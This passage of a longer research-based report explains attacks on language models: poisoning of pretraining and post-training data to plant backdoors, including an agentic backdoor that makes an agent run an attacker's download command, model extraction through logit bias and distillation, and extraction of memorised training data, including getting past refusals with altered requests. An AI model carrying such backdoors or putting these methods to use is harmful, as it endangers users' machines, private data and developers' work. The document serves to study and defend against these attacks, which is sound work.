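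Souly and colleagues didn't test their 72 models this way, but they ran a simulated safety stage on the models that switched to German, training them on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and a longer run brought it close to zero on Pythia. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in this test, although later papers sometimes cite the work as showing that backdoors survive fine-tuning. The test favoured the defender, who knew the planted behaviour was answering in German and trained directly against it.

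The strongest evidence of a harmful backdoor surviving clean training comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make an agent working on a user's computer run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program. If this works, the attacker can change the program at any time without touching the model again. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoned only the pre-training data, and then turned each model into an agent using three stages of clean training.

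The researchers compared poison written as sample conversations, in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command, with poison written as ordinary-looking texts, such as technical notes, which state as a fact that the trigger calls for the command. They also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's machines.

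With 0.1% of the data poisoned, factual documents and the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command, so an average success rate of about 8% per attempt could be enough to produce that figure. The rare-character trigger worked on 10.5% of prompts. When the poisoned data consisted of sample conversations instead, the success rate was 3.2% with the file-path trigger and zero with the rare characters. The poisoned models never produced the command on ordinary command-line tasks without a trigger, and they scored about as well as clean models on tests of general ability.

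Poisoning 0.1% of this dataset takes about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare-character trigger, and the final agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. Their documents were short, about 200 tokens each, so they used about 500,000 tokens in total, close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. Roughly the same amount of poison that reliably produced gibberish in a raw model had only a slight effect on a finished agent. Hu and colleagues ran this test only once at each poisoning level, and one of the lower levels had a smaller effect than a level with less poison, so the 1.4% is a rough figure. Even so, it suggests that a complicated behaviour needs far more than 250 documents.

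#### Why some planted behaviour survives

In the agent experiment, the backdoor became stronger with model size. For the file-path trigger, the final success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for slanted beliefs, which survived fine-tuning less well in larger models. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with planted comments that favoured one company over another. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect through fine-tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Before fine-tuning, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning, it did so in 54.0%, against 51.3% for the clean model.

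The difference may come from what the later training covers. Ordinary chat data can change how a model phrases opinions and comparisons in general, but it doesn't contain the attacker's trigger. This would also explain why safety training, which works directly on refusals, removed the backdoor that Zhang and colleagues designed to get around them. But in a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which both Zhang and Souly discuss, backdoors survived safety training, particularly in larger models. Hubinger's team had planted them by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which is a much stronger form of control than publishing web pages.

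None of these pre-training experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has about nine times as many, and Hu and colleagues describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger than their own. They expect the problem to be at least as serious in those larger models, but they lacked the resources to check.

Modern developers also use far more text per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on almost 6 trillion tokens, or roughly 850 per parameter, compared with 10 to 40 in Souly and colleagues' runs. In Olmo 3's dataset, 250 of their documents would make up about 0.000007% of the tokens. If the number of documents needed stays nearly constant, 250 would still work, but none of these studies tested a ratio that extreme. The agent experiment also left out the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which developers such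 as the Olmo team train on selected data.

### Control at different stages of training

Almost anyone can contribute to pre-training data, but an attacker can't choose when the model is trained on the poisoned data or what training follows. Fewer people can tamper with the data used in later stages, but an attacker who can do so needs less poisoned data, and there is less subsequent training on clean data to remove the backdoor.

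In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the instruction data contained 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. When 90 of these refusal examples (2%) were poisoned, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of prompts containing the trigger. Further training on clean pairs of better and worse answers deactivated the backdoor. An attacker who wanted it to last would also have had to poison the pairs.

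Human feedback gives an attacker less direct control. People compare two answers from a model, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a malicious annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each and marks the more harmful answer as the better one.

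Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 examples, was enough to cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Getting the backdoor into the language model took about 5%, or roughly 2,100 examples. Rando and Tramèr explain that the annotator can choose requests and rank answers but can't write the answers, so during the final stage the language model has to produce a harmful answer by itself before the reward model can reward it. The attack also relied on the developer using the same requests in both stages. Fewer examples were enough when the developer trained for longer or the attacker concentrated on one harmful topic.

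The table compares amounts of poison that worked at each stage. These amounts are not strict minimums, because the experiments used different models and definitions of success.

| Stage | Poisoned examples | Share of data | Planted behaviour | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 250 | 0.00016% (largest model) | Gibberish, before any fine-tuning | Souly and colleagues |
| Pre-training | About 500,000 | 0.1% | Malicious command, after fine-tuning | Hu and colleagues |
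| Instruction data | 90 | 0.4% | Answering harmful requests | *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* |
| Human feedback | About 2,100 | 5% | Answering harmful requests | Rando and Tramèr |

The online retailer's support tickets are instruction data, so 50 to 100 poisoned ones could be enough to plant a backdoor. A customer could submit that many complaints under different names. But each ticket also contains a reply written by the support staff, and the assistant learns from that reply. A customer who wants the assistant to approve every refund request that mentions a certain phrase would first have to get the staff to approve such requests. An employee who selects or edits the tickets can change both the complaints and the replies, and so can have a much better chance of success than the customer, even though both have training-data control over the same dataset.

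The retailer has no say over the pre-training data at all. Its assistant inherits whatever the supplier's model has learned, including any backdoor.

### Defences and what they assume

Carlini and colleagues recommend cryptographic hashes to defend against poisoning through expired domains. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file in any way changes the code. A dataset's maintainers publish a hash alongside each address, and anyone who downloads the data discards files whose hashes don't match. Maintainers of six datasets have adopted this defence. It works only if the maintainers are honest and the material was harmless when they first collected it. A page that already contained a malicious comment at that point will still match its hash.

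Checking images against hashes also discards a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images five years later. They found 2.9 million still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, largely because websites routinely resize and recompress pictures. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker could design an image to pass the check.

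One proposed defense for Wikipedia is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Based on past records, this would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%. The defense depends on an editor noticing the edit, so someone who makes a series of small, plausible changes to a rarely visited article might get past it.

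Filtering covers more of the web, but if a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who plants 10,000 gets 100 through, which was too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but planting 25,000 gets 250 through, which was enough. Existing filters are far less selective. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with real ones, so the filters were mostly rejecting pages for other reasons.

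Whether a filter catches poisoned text depends on how the attacker writes it. Random characters and copied chat formats are easy to search for. The technical notes in the agent experiment used no chat format, and those written for the file-path trigger contained no odd string either. The notes also worked better than the sample conversations. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted claims. The rewriting model is supposed to preserve a text's claims, so it tends to keep false ones that read well.

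Developers can also keep provenance records, which show where each piece of text came from and when. They could then give less weight to pages that accept anonymous comments, separate comments from the main article, or flag text that appeared between two crawls. Graf and colleagues suggest all three but didn't test them. Provenance helps if attackers are confined to sources that the developer distrusts, but less if they can put text in trusted ones. An attacker who buys an expired domain takes over its good reputation, and attackers can also edit Wikipedia, which is among the sources that developers trust most.

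If poisoned data gets through, the developer can look for the backdoor in the finished model. Souly and colleagues review methods that search the user's input for strange strings, try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, or compare the model's internal patterns with those of clean models. Searching for strange strings would miss a trigger made of ordinary file paths, and it would raise false alarms because normal inputs contain plenty of odd text. Testing the model's general ability doesn't reveal a backdoor, since backdoored models do about as well as clean ones.

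Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check what an agent is about to do. The agent has to issue a malicious command before it can do any harm, so software outside the model can block commands that aren't on an approved list or ask a person to confirm them. The retailer, for example, could have staff approve refunds above a certain amount. These checks need no knowledge of the poison or the trigger, but they work only when the planted behaviour is an action that someone can recognise as dangerous. They would miss a model that has learned to recommend one company's products over another's, because its output looks like ordinary text.

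## Query access: copying a model through its interface

Model extraction means copying some or all of a model from its answers, and it requires only query access. How much an attacker learns from each answer depends on what the interface returns and which settings the user can change.

### Degrees of query access

Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into probabilities:

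pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E, and gives them scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and −1. The probabilities are then about 3%, 9%, 24%, 64% and 0.4%.

A user who receives only text, like the retailer's customers, sees one token drawn at random from these probabilities. The user has to send the same prompt many times to estimate the probabilities, and E would appear only about once in 231 answers.

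This is easier if the user can set the temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature before it calculates the probabilities, so a temperature of 2 brings the probabilities closer together, and E appears about once in 28 answers. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the user learns only that D comes first.

Some interfaces also return the logarithms of the probabilities (log-probabilities) for the few most likely tokens. In the toy case, the top two would be −0.44 for D and −1.44 for C. The gap between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the gap between their scores, so an attacker can learn from a single query that C's score is exactly 1 below D's.

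Logit bias is a number that the user adds to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to keep a model's answers to "yes" and "no". In early 2024, OpenAI's interface accepted a bias between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens. An attacker can use it to push any token into the short list of tokens whose log-probabilities the interface returns. Suppose the attacker adds 10 to the score of token E, and the interface then returns a log-probability of −0.01 for E and −5.01 for token D. E is 5 ahead of D with a bias of 10, so its original score is 5 below D's. Repeating this for every token gives the complete list of scores relative to D.

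An attacker who can set logit biases but can't see log-probabilities can still find the tokens' scores by trial and error. If, at a temperature of zero, adding a bias of 8 to token E makes the model output E instead of token D, but a bias of 4 does not, then the gap between their scores is between 4 and 8. Each further query halves that range.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) measures how many queries such methods need to recover each score and how precise the recovered scores are.

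| Access | Queries per score | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias; top five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Logit bias of 0 or −1 only; top log-probability | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Logit bias; no log-probabilities (simple search) | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Logit bias; no log-probabilities (best method) | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The attack still works when the interface hides log-probabilities, but the best method without them takes about fifteen times as many queries as the method that uses them.

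### Recovering a model's last layer

The scores are useful to an attacker because of how the model calculates them. Everything before the last layer turns the prompt into a hidden vector x, a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W x

The hidden dimension h is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Only 8,192 numbers determine the 32,000 scores, so the scores can't all vary independently.

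Suppose the toy model has two hidden dimensions. The table shows its last layer and the scores it gives for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, x = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, x = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, x = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| E | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the scores, not W or the hidden vectors. But for every token, the third score is twice the second minus the first. The scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two columns. The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of columns that can be combined to produce all the others. Here the rank is 2, so the attacker knows that the model has two hidden dimensions.

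With a real model, rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact combination of the others. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into independent directions and gives the size of each. For the fifteen scores above, the sizes are about 16.5, 3.6 and 0. With rounding errors, the last would be tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for the steepest drop from one size to the next. This drop appears only if the attacker uses more prompts than the model has hidden dimensions.

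Carlini and colleagues first tried this on six models whose dimensions were public. Their estimates were within 1 of the true dimension for five of them. For the smallest, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model uses only 757 directions at its usual numerical precision.

#### What the attacker gets

The same decomposition recovers the last layer W, except for an unknown h × h matrix G, so the attacker obtains W G instead of W. In the toy case, they could take the first two columns of scores as their version of the layer. This version contains different numbers from W, but it produces the same answers if the hidden vectors change to match.

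An attacker cannot determine which version is the real one, however many queries they make. If a developer doubled every number in the first column of W and halved the first number of every hidden vector, all the scores would stay the same. Carlini and colleagues proved that this makes exact recovery impossible for standard language models. In theory, an attacker could narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, but the researchers had no efficient way to do so.

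With OpenAI's permission, they then attacked five of its commercial models.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Queries to find it | Cost | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
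| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the recovered layer matched the real one almost perfectly after accounting for G.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, it has about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. They also saw no obvious way to recover the layer before it, because the earlier layers are not simple matrix multiplications. The hidden dimension is more informative because it tends to rise with a model's total size, which many developers keep secret.

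The attack showed that a secret parameter could leak through two ordinary settings. After the researchers reported it, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities that users see, and Google also changed its interface. Methods that need no log-probabilities still worked against a design like OpenAI's, but they needed more queries.

### Three kinds of copy

An exact copy has the same weights as the original. Outputs alone don't reveal the exact weights of the last layer, because they leave the matrix G unknown. Developers often store weights in four or eight bits, which could in principle help an attacker, because few choices of G would turn every recovered number into one of the permitted values. Finding the right G is an extremely hard computational problem in general, so stealing the weight file is a more practical way to get an exact copy.

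A functionally equivalent copy may have different weights but gives the same output for every input. Researchers have made such copies of small networks by changing an input slightly, measuring how the output changes, and reconstructing the network from those measurements. These methods don't work on a large language model, partly because its inputs are tokens. An attacker can add 0.001 to a pixel value but can't change a token by such a small amount. Carlini and colleagues also point out that language models are far larger than any network copied this way, contain components the methods can't handle, and return numbers with limited precision.

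A copy of selected skills only has to do well on the tasks the attacker cares about. It can have a different architecture and vocabulary, and it can disagree with the original on all other tasks. An equivalent copy has to reproduce even the original's mistakes, which an attacker who wants a good programming assistant would prefer to leave out. Copying selected skills is therefore much easier, and text alone is enough to do it.

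### Distillation

The usual method for copying skills is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, saves the replies, and fine-tunes the student on the pairs. AI companies regularly use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. It counts as model extraction when the teacher's owner hasn't agreed to it.

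A rival of the online retailer could copy the support assistant by sending thousands of invented complaints through the chat box and training its own model on the replies. That model would learn to answer much as the retailer's staff used to, although the rival would never have seen any of their tickets. The rival wouldn't need log-probabilities, logit bias or knowledge of the assistant's architecture.

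The most valuable text is often a model's reasoning trace, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. A student trained on traces can imitate the teacher's reasoning as well as its conclusions. Developers often hide the full traces from users for this reason. Google's Gemini models usually return only a summary, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

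Attackers have looked for ways around this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Those grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the student would learn from the teacher's judgement of its answers without copying the teacher's wording.

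### Campaigns that companies disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, three American AI companies reported large distillation campaigns against their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group described more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy its abilities in languages other than English. It didn't name those responsible, and it said Google's systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

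OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on the same day, 12 February. The News quotes the memo as saying that accounts linked to employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that, in OpenAI's view, Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning traces and now combined generated data with extensive cleaning and training on preferences.

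Anthropic reported much larger numbers on 23 February. It attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all through about 24,000 accounts that it considered fraudulent. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic made further accusations in a letter to two US senators about operators it linked to Alibaba. *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網, reports the letter's figures. In September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), on activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes Anthropic's claims against seven Chinese laboratories.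 The table lists the main figures, all of which come from the accusing companies.

| Source | Laboratory | Period | Accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Unnamed | – | – | Over 100,000 prompts |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | – | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| 台灣產經新聞網 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | About 25,000 | Over 28.8 million |
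| Infobae | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 3,500 | Over 151 million |
| Infobae | Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | – | Over 23 million |
| Infobae | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | – | Over 12.1 million |
| Infobae | Zhipu | June to July 2026 | – | Over 3.4 million |

The two Alibaba rows overlap in time but give very different numbers of accounts, so they can't simply be added together.

Some of the September claims describe a different way of collecting prompts. According to Infobae, Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding about 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days and presenting Claude's replies to those customers as its own model's. If so, Moonshot didn't have to invent the prompts, and because real customers wrote them, the traffic would also look more like ordinary use.

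Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, account metadata and information from other companies, but that evidence is private. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with these firms and cites the campaigns in support of US limits on chip exports. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) similarly describes Google's quarterly assessments as casting the company as both victim and hero. The US government has backed the general accusation. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other agencies accused six named Chinese firms of systematically mining American models since 2024. The agencies may have relied partly on what the American companies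 told them.

DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the OpenAI memo, according to The News. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article on the June letter. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress. SenseTime was among the seven laboratories that Anthropic named three months later. Computer Weekly notes that many people have also accused the American companies of training on other people's data without permission.

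The number of exchanges doesn't show how good the resulting copies were. Anthropic claims that the laboratories' rapid progress depends in significant part on American models, but its February post includes no measurement of this. A fair test would compare the same student model trained with and without Claude's answers, and only the laboratories could run that test on their own models. Michael Kratsios made a more limited claim in a US government memo from April 2026. According to ASIS International, he warned that distillation could produce models that appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, which is about what one would expect from copying selected skills.

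Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a distilled model learns from the examples its developer chooses. If the answers collected from the original include no refusals, the distilled model won't learn to refuse from them.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

The simplest defence against recovering the last layer is to return less information. A provider could remove logit bias or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop the attack but give developers less control over a model's output. It could also refuse requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, which Carlini and colleagues estimate would make the attack about ten times more expensive. Adding random noise to the scores also protects the last layer, but enough noise makes the model less useful.

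Another option is to mislead the attacker. The researchers widened GPT-2 Small's last layer with directions that carried only faint noise, so that its hidden dimension appeared to be 1,024 instead of 768. These additions were too weak to noticeably change the model's predictions, so the defence has little effect on honest users.

None of these measures stops distillation, which needs only the text that every customer pays for. Summarising the reasoning traces removes the most useful part of that text, but it also prevents honest users who get a wrong answer from reading the full reasoning to find the mistake.

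#### Limits and account checks

A limit on queries works only if the attacker can't open more accounts. Infobae reports that the campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. If each account had been limited to 100 a day, the operators would have needed about 30,000 accounts. That is not many more than the earlier campaigns used, and Anthropic says that a single reseller network ran over 20,000 at once. The limit would barely hinder a smaller campaign, since fifty accounts could still collect 150,000 answers in a month. But it would shut out a busy retailer whose assistant handles 5,000 messages a day.

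Providers can set higher limits for customers whose identity they have checked. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes attackers had most often used to set up false accounts. Students, independent researchers and small companies therefore must prove more about themselves before they get access. Resellers weaken the checks because the provider may see only the reseller, not the person who wrote the prompt.

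A provider can't always decide whether to serve a customer from their identity alone. 台灣產經新聞網 cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which US export rules allowed. A provider that accepts such customers has to judge them by how they use their access.

#### Detection

A single distillation prompt can look ordinary, like Anthropic's example of a request for careful data analysis with the reasoning shown. Anthropic therefore looks for tens of thousands of prompts that share a structure, concentrate on a few valuable skills, and come from accounts that share payment methods or send requests at coordinated times. Reseller networks respond by mixing distillation prompts with other customers' traffic.

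Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many honest users, because they greatly outnumber the attackers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 3,500 belong to a distillation campaign, and its detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 3,325 attacker accounts and 9,965 honest ones, so closing every flagged account would shut out about three honest customers for each attacker account closed. Evidence that links accounts to each other should reduce these errors, but the provider has to store and compare what its customers send to find it. Carlini and colleagues warn that a shared record of this kind is itself a privacy risk, and that researchers have often found ways around earlier detectors.

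Providers can also respond to suspected copying without closing the account. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions real-time defences that can make a student model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse. Anthropic is developing safeguards with the same aim and says they should not affect legitimate customers. That is difficult to guarantee, because a change that makes an answer less useful for training could also make it less useful to read, and a wrongly flagged customer would have no obvious way to notice the change.

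## Query access: recovering training data from a model

A customer who uses the retailer's chat box may be able to recover text that the assistant was trained on. If one of the old support tickets contains someone's home address, a model that has memorised the ticket could repeat the address to a stranger. The address would come from the model's weights, not from the system prompt or the emails the assistant looks up, which attackers reach in other ways.

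A model has memorised a training sequence, roughly, when it gives that sequence an unusually high probability. Training raises the probability of every token in every document. A model can predict most text by learning general patterns, such as grammar or the usual form of an apology, but no pattern predicts a phone number, so the model can only predict it by storing it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

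Membership inference tests whether a record the attacker already has was in the training set. Training-data extraction recovers the text of a record the attacker doesn't have, or has only in part. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a clinic fine-tuned a model only on letters from patients with one disease, anyone who confirmed that a letter was in the set would learn the patient's diagnosis.

### Testing whether a record was in the training set

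Models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better than similar new text. The usual measure is the loss, the average negative log-probability of the tokens, which is lower when the model predicts better. But a low loss by itself is weak evidence that a text was in the training data, since any competent model predicts stock phrases well.

Stronger attacks compare the model with many reference models that the attacker trains, some with the record in their data and some without it. Suppose a ticket has a loss of about 2.9 in reference models trained on it and 3.1 in the rest. If its loss in the retailer's model is 2.92, it was probably in the training set. This attack needs output scores, so a customer who receives only text can't run it directly.

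Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters to test this kind of attack. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random training record above a random record that was not in the training data. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

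When the models trained once on each record, with about 20 tokens per parameter, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. More passes through the data helped the attacker, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Developers often make several passes through a small fine-tuning set, so the retailer's tickets are probably easier to identify as training data than a web page from pre-training.

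These figures overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because a real attacker would rarely know the training setup or have enough compute to train 128 reference models, the number used in most of the tests. Some earlier papers reported an AUC of around 0.8 with attacks that needed much less compute, but they used text written after the model's training as their non-members. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attack can do well on such a test by detecting differences between old and new text.

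Successful membership inference also didn't lead to extraction. Of the 1,000 records that the attack scored highest on the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were in the training set. Hayes and colleagues calculated that even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Generating, ranking and checking

An attacker with no particular record in mind can collect a large number of outputs, rank them by signs of memorisation, and check the best candidates against known text. One way to rank them is to compare how well the model predicts an output with how far ordinary compression software can shrink it. A postal address that the model predicts as easily as a word repeated fifty times is more suspicious, because the address hardly compresses while the repeated word compresses well.

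In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) counted an extraction as verbatim if the output contained a run of at least 50 tokens, about 38 words, from the training set. To choose this length, they looked for chance overlaps between existing datasets and later news articles. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that figure to be safe.

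The check requires a copy of the text, which researchers often have. Someone trying to recover private tickets has no copy and must rely on the ranking, so they may not know which recovered addresses are real.

#### Exposure of a planted string

Developers can test their own models by planting a random string in the training data and measuring how strongly the model prefers it to the alternatives. Carlini and others introduced a measure for this in 2019, called exposure:

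exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

|R| is the number of strings the developer could have planted. The rank is the planted string's position when all of them are listed from most to least probable according to the model.

Suppose the retailer adds a fake ticket containing the sentence "my locker code is 4821", with the four digits chosen at random. There are 10,000 possible codes, and log₂ 10,000 is about 13.3. If the model ranks 4821 first, the exposure is 13.3 bits. If 4821 ranks fifth, the exposure is 13.3 − log₂ 5, or about 11 bits, and an attacker who tried the codes in the model's order would find it on the fifth guess. A code absent from the training data would typically rank about 5,000th, with an exposure of 1 bit.

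### The 2023 attack on ChatGPT

Before 2023, extraction attacks seemed to recover very little training data. One team confirmed about 600 memorised examples from GPT-2 by searching Google by hand for text the model had produced. Nasr and colleagues suspected that manual checking had limited this count. They prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and searched the training data automatically for matches. They found between 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised sequences per model.

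They then tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI hadn't published its training data, so they merged four public datasets into a 9-terabyte substitute. When they prompted the model with random snippets, only 0.02% of the output matched the substitute. But when they asked it to repeat a single word forever, it sometimes stopped after a few hundred repetitions and produced unrelated text, some of it copied from training data. They suspect that the repetition acted like the marker that separates documents during pre-training, after which a model starts a new text.

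The 2023 paper reports extracting more than 10,000 unique training examples for $200 of queries. A later version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 for the same amount. The longest was over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs the team examined for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

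The team told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. Afterwards, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT flagged such requests. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why* noted that OpenAI's written usage policies didn't forbid them.

OpenAI's response blocked one way of extracting the text, but the 2025 paper describes another, which uses OpenAI's fine-tuning interface to train the chat model to continue text. After this training, the model produced training data in more than 23% of attempts. This attack requires some model control as well as query access. The repeated-word attack worked poorly on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, where $113 of queries recovered only 23 examples.

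### Extracting whole books

For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried in August and September 2025 to extract thirteen books from four commercial models through interfaces that returned only text. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply came close enough to the original, they kept asking for more until the model refused, the book ended or their query budget ran out.

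Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the requests to continue.

| Model | Altered requests | Requests to continue | Cost | Share of book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
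| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |

The last column counts only passages of at least 100 words that match the book almost exactly and appear in the right order. The settings differed for each model, so the rows do not rank the models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the end of the first chapter, so it may have memorised more of the book than it produced.

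Harry Potter is also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised, yet most of their attempts recovered 10% of the book or less. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training had ended, and extraction failed at the first step on every model.

They notified the companies on 9 September 2025 and found three months later that the method still worked on some of the systems. All four companies have since released newer models, for which these percentages may differ.

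### Memorised text and predictable text

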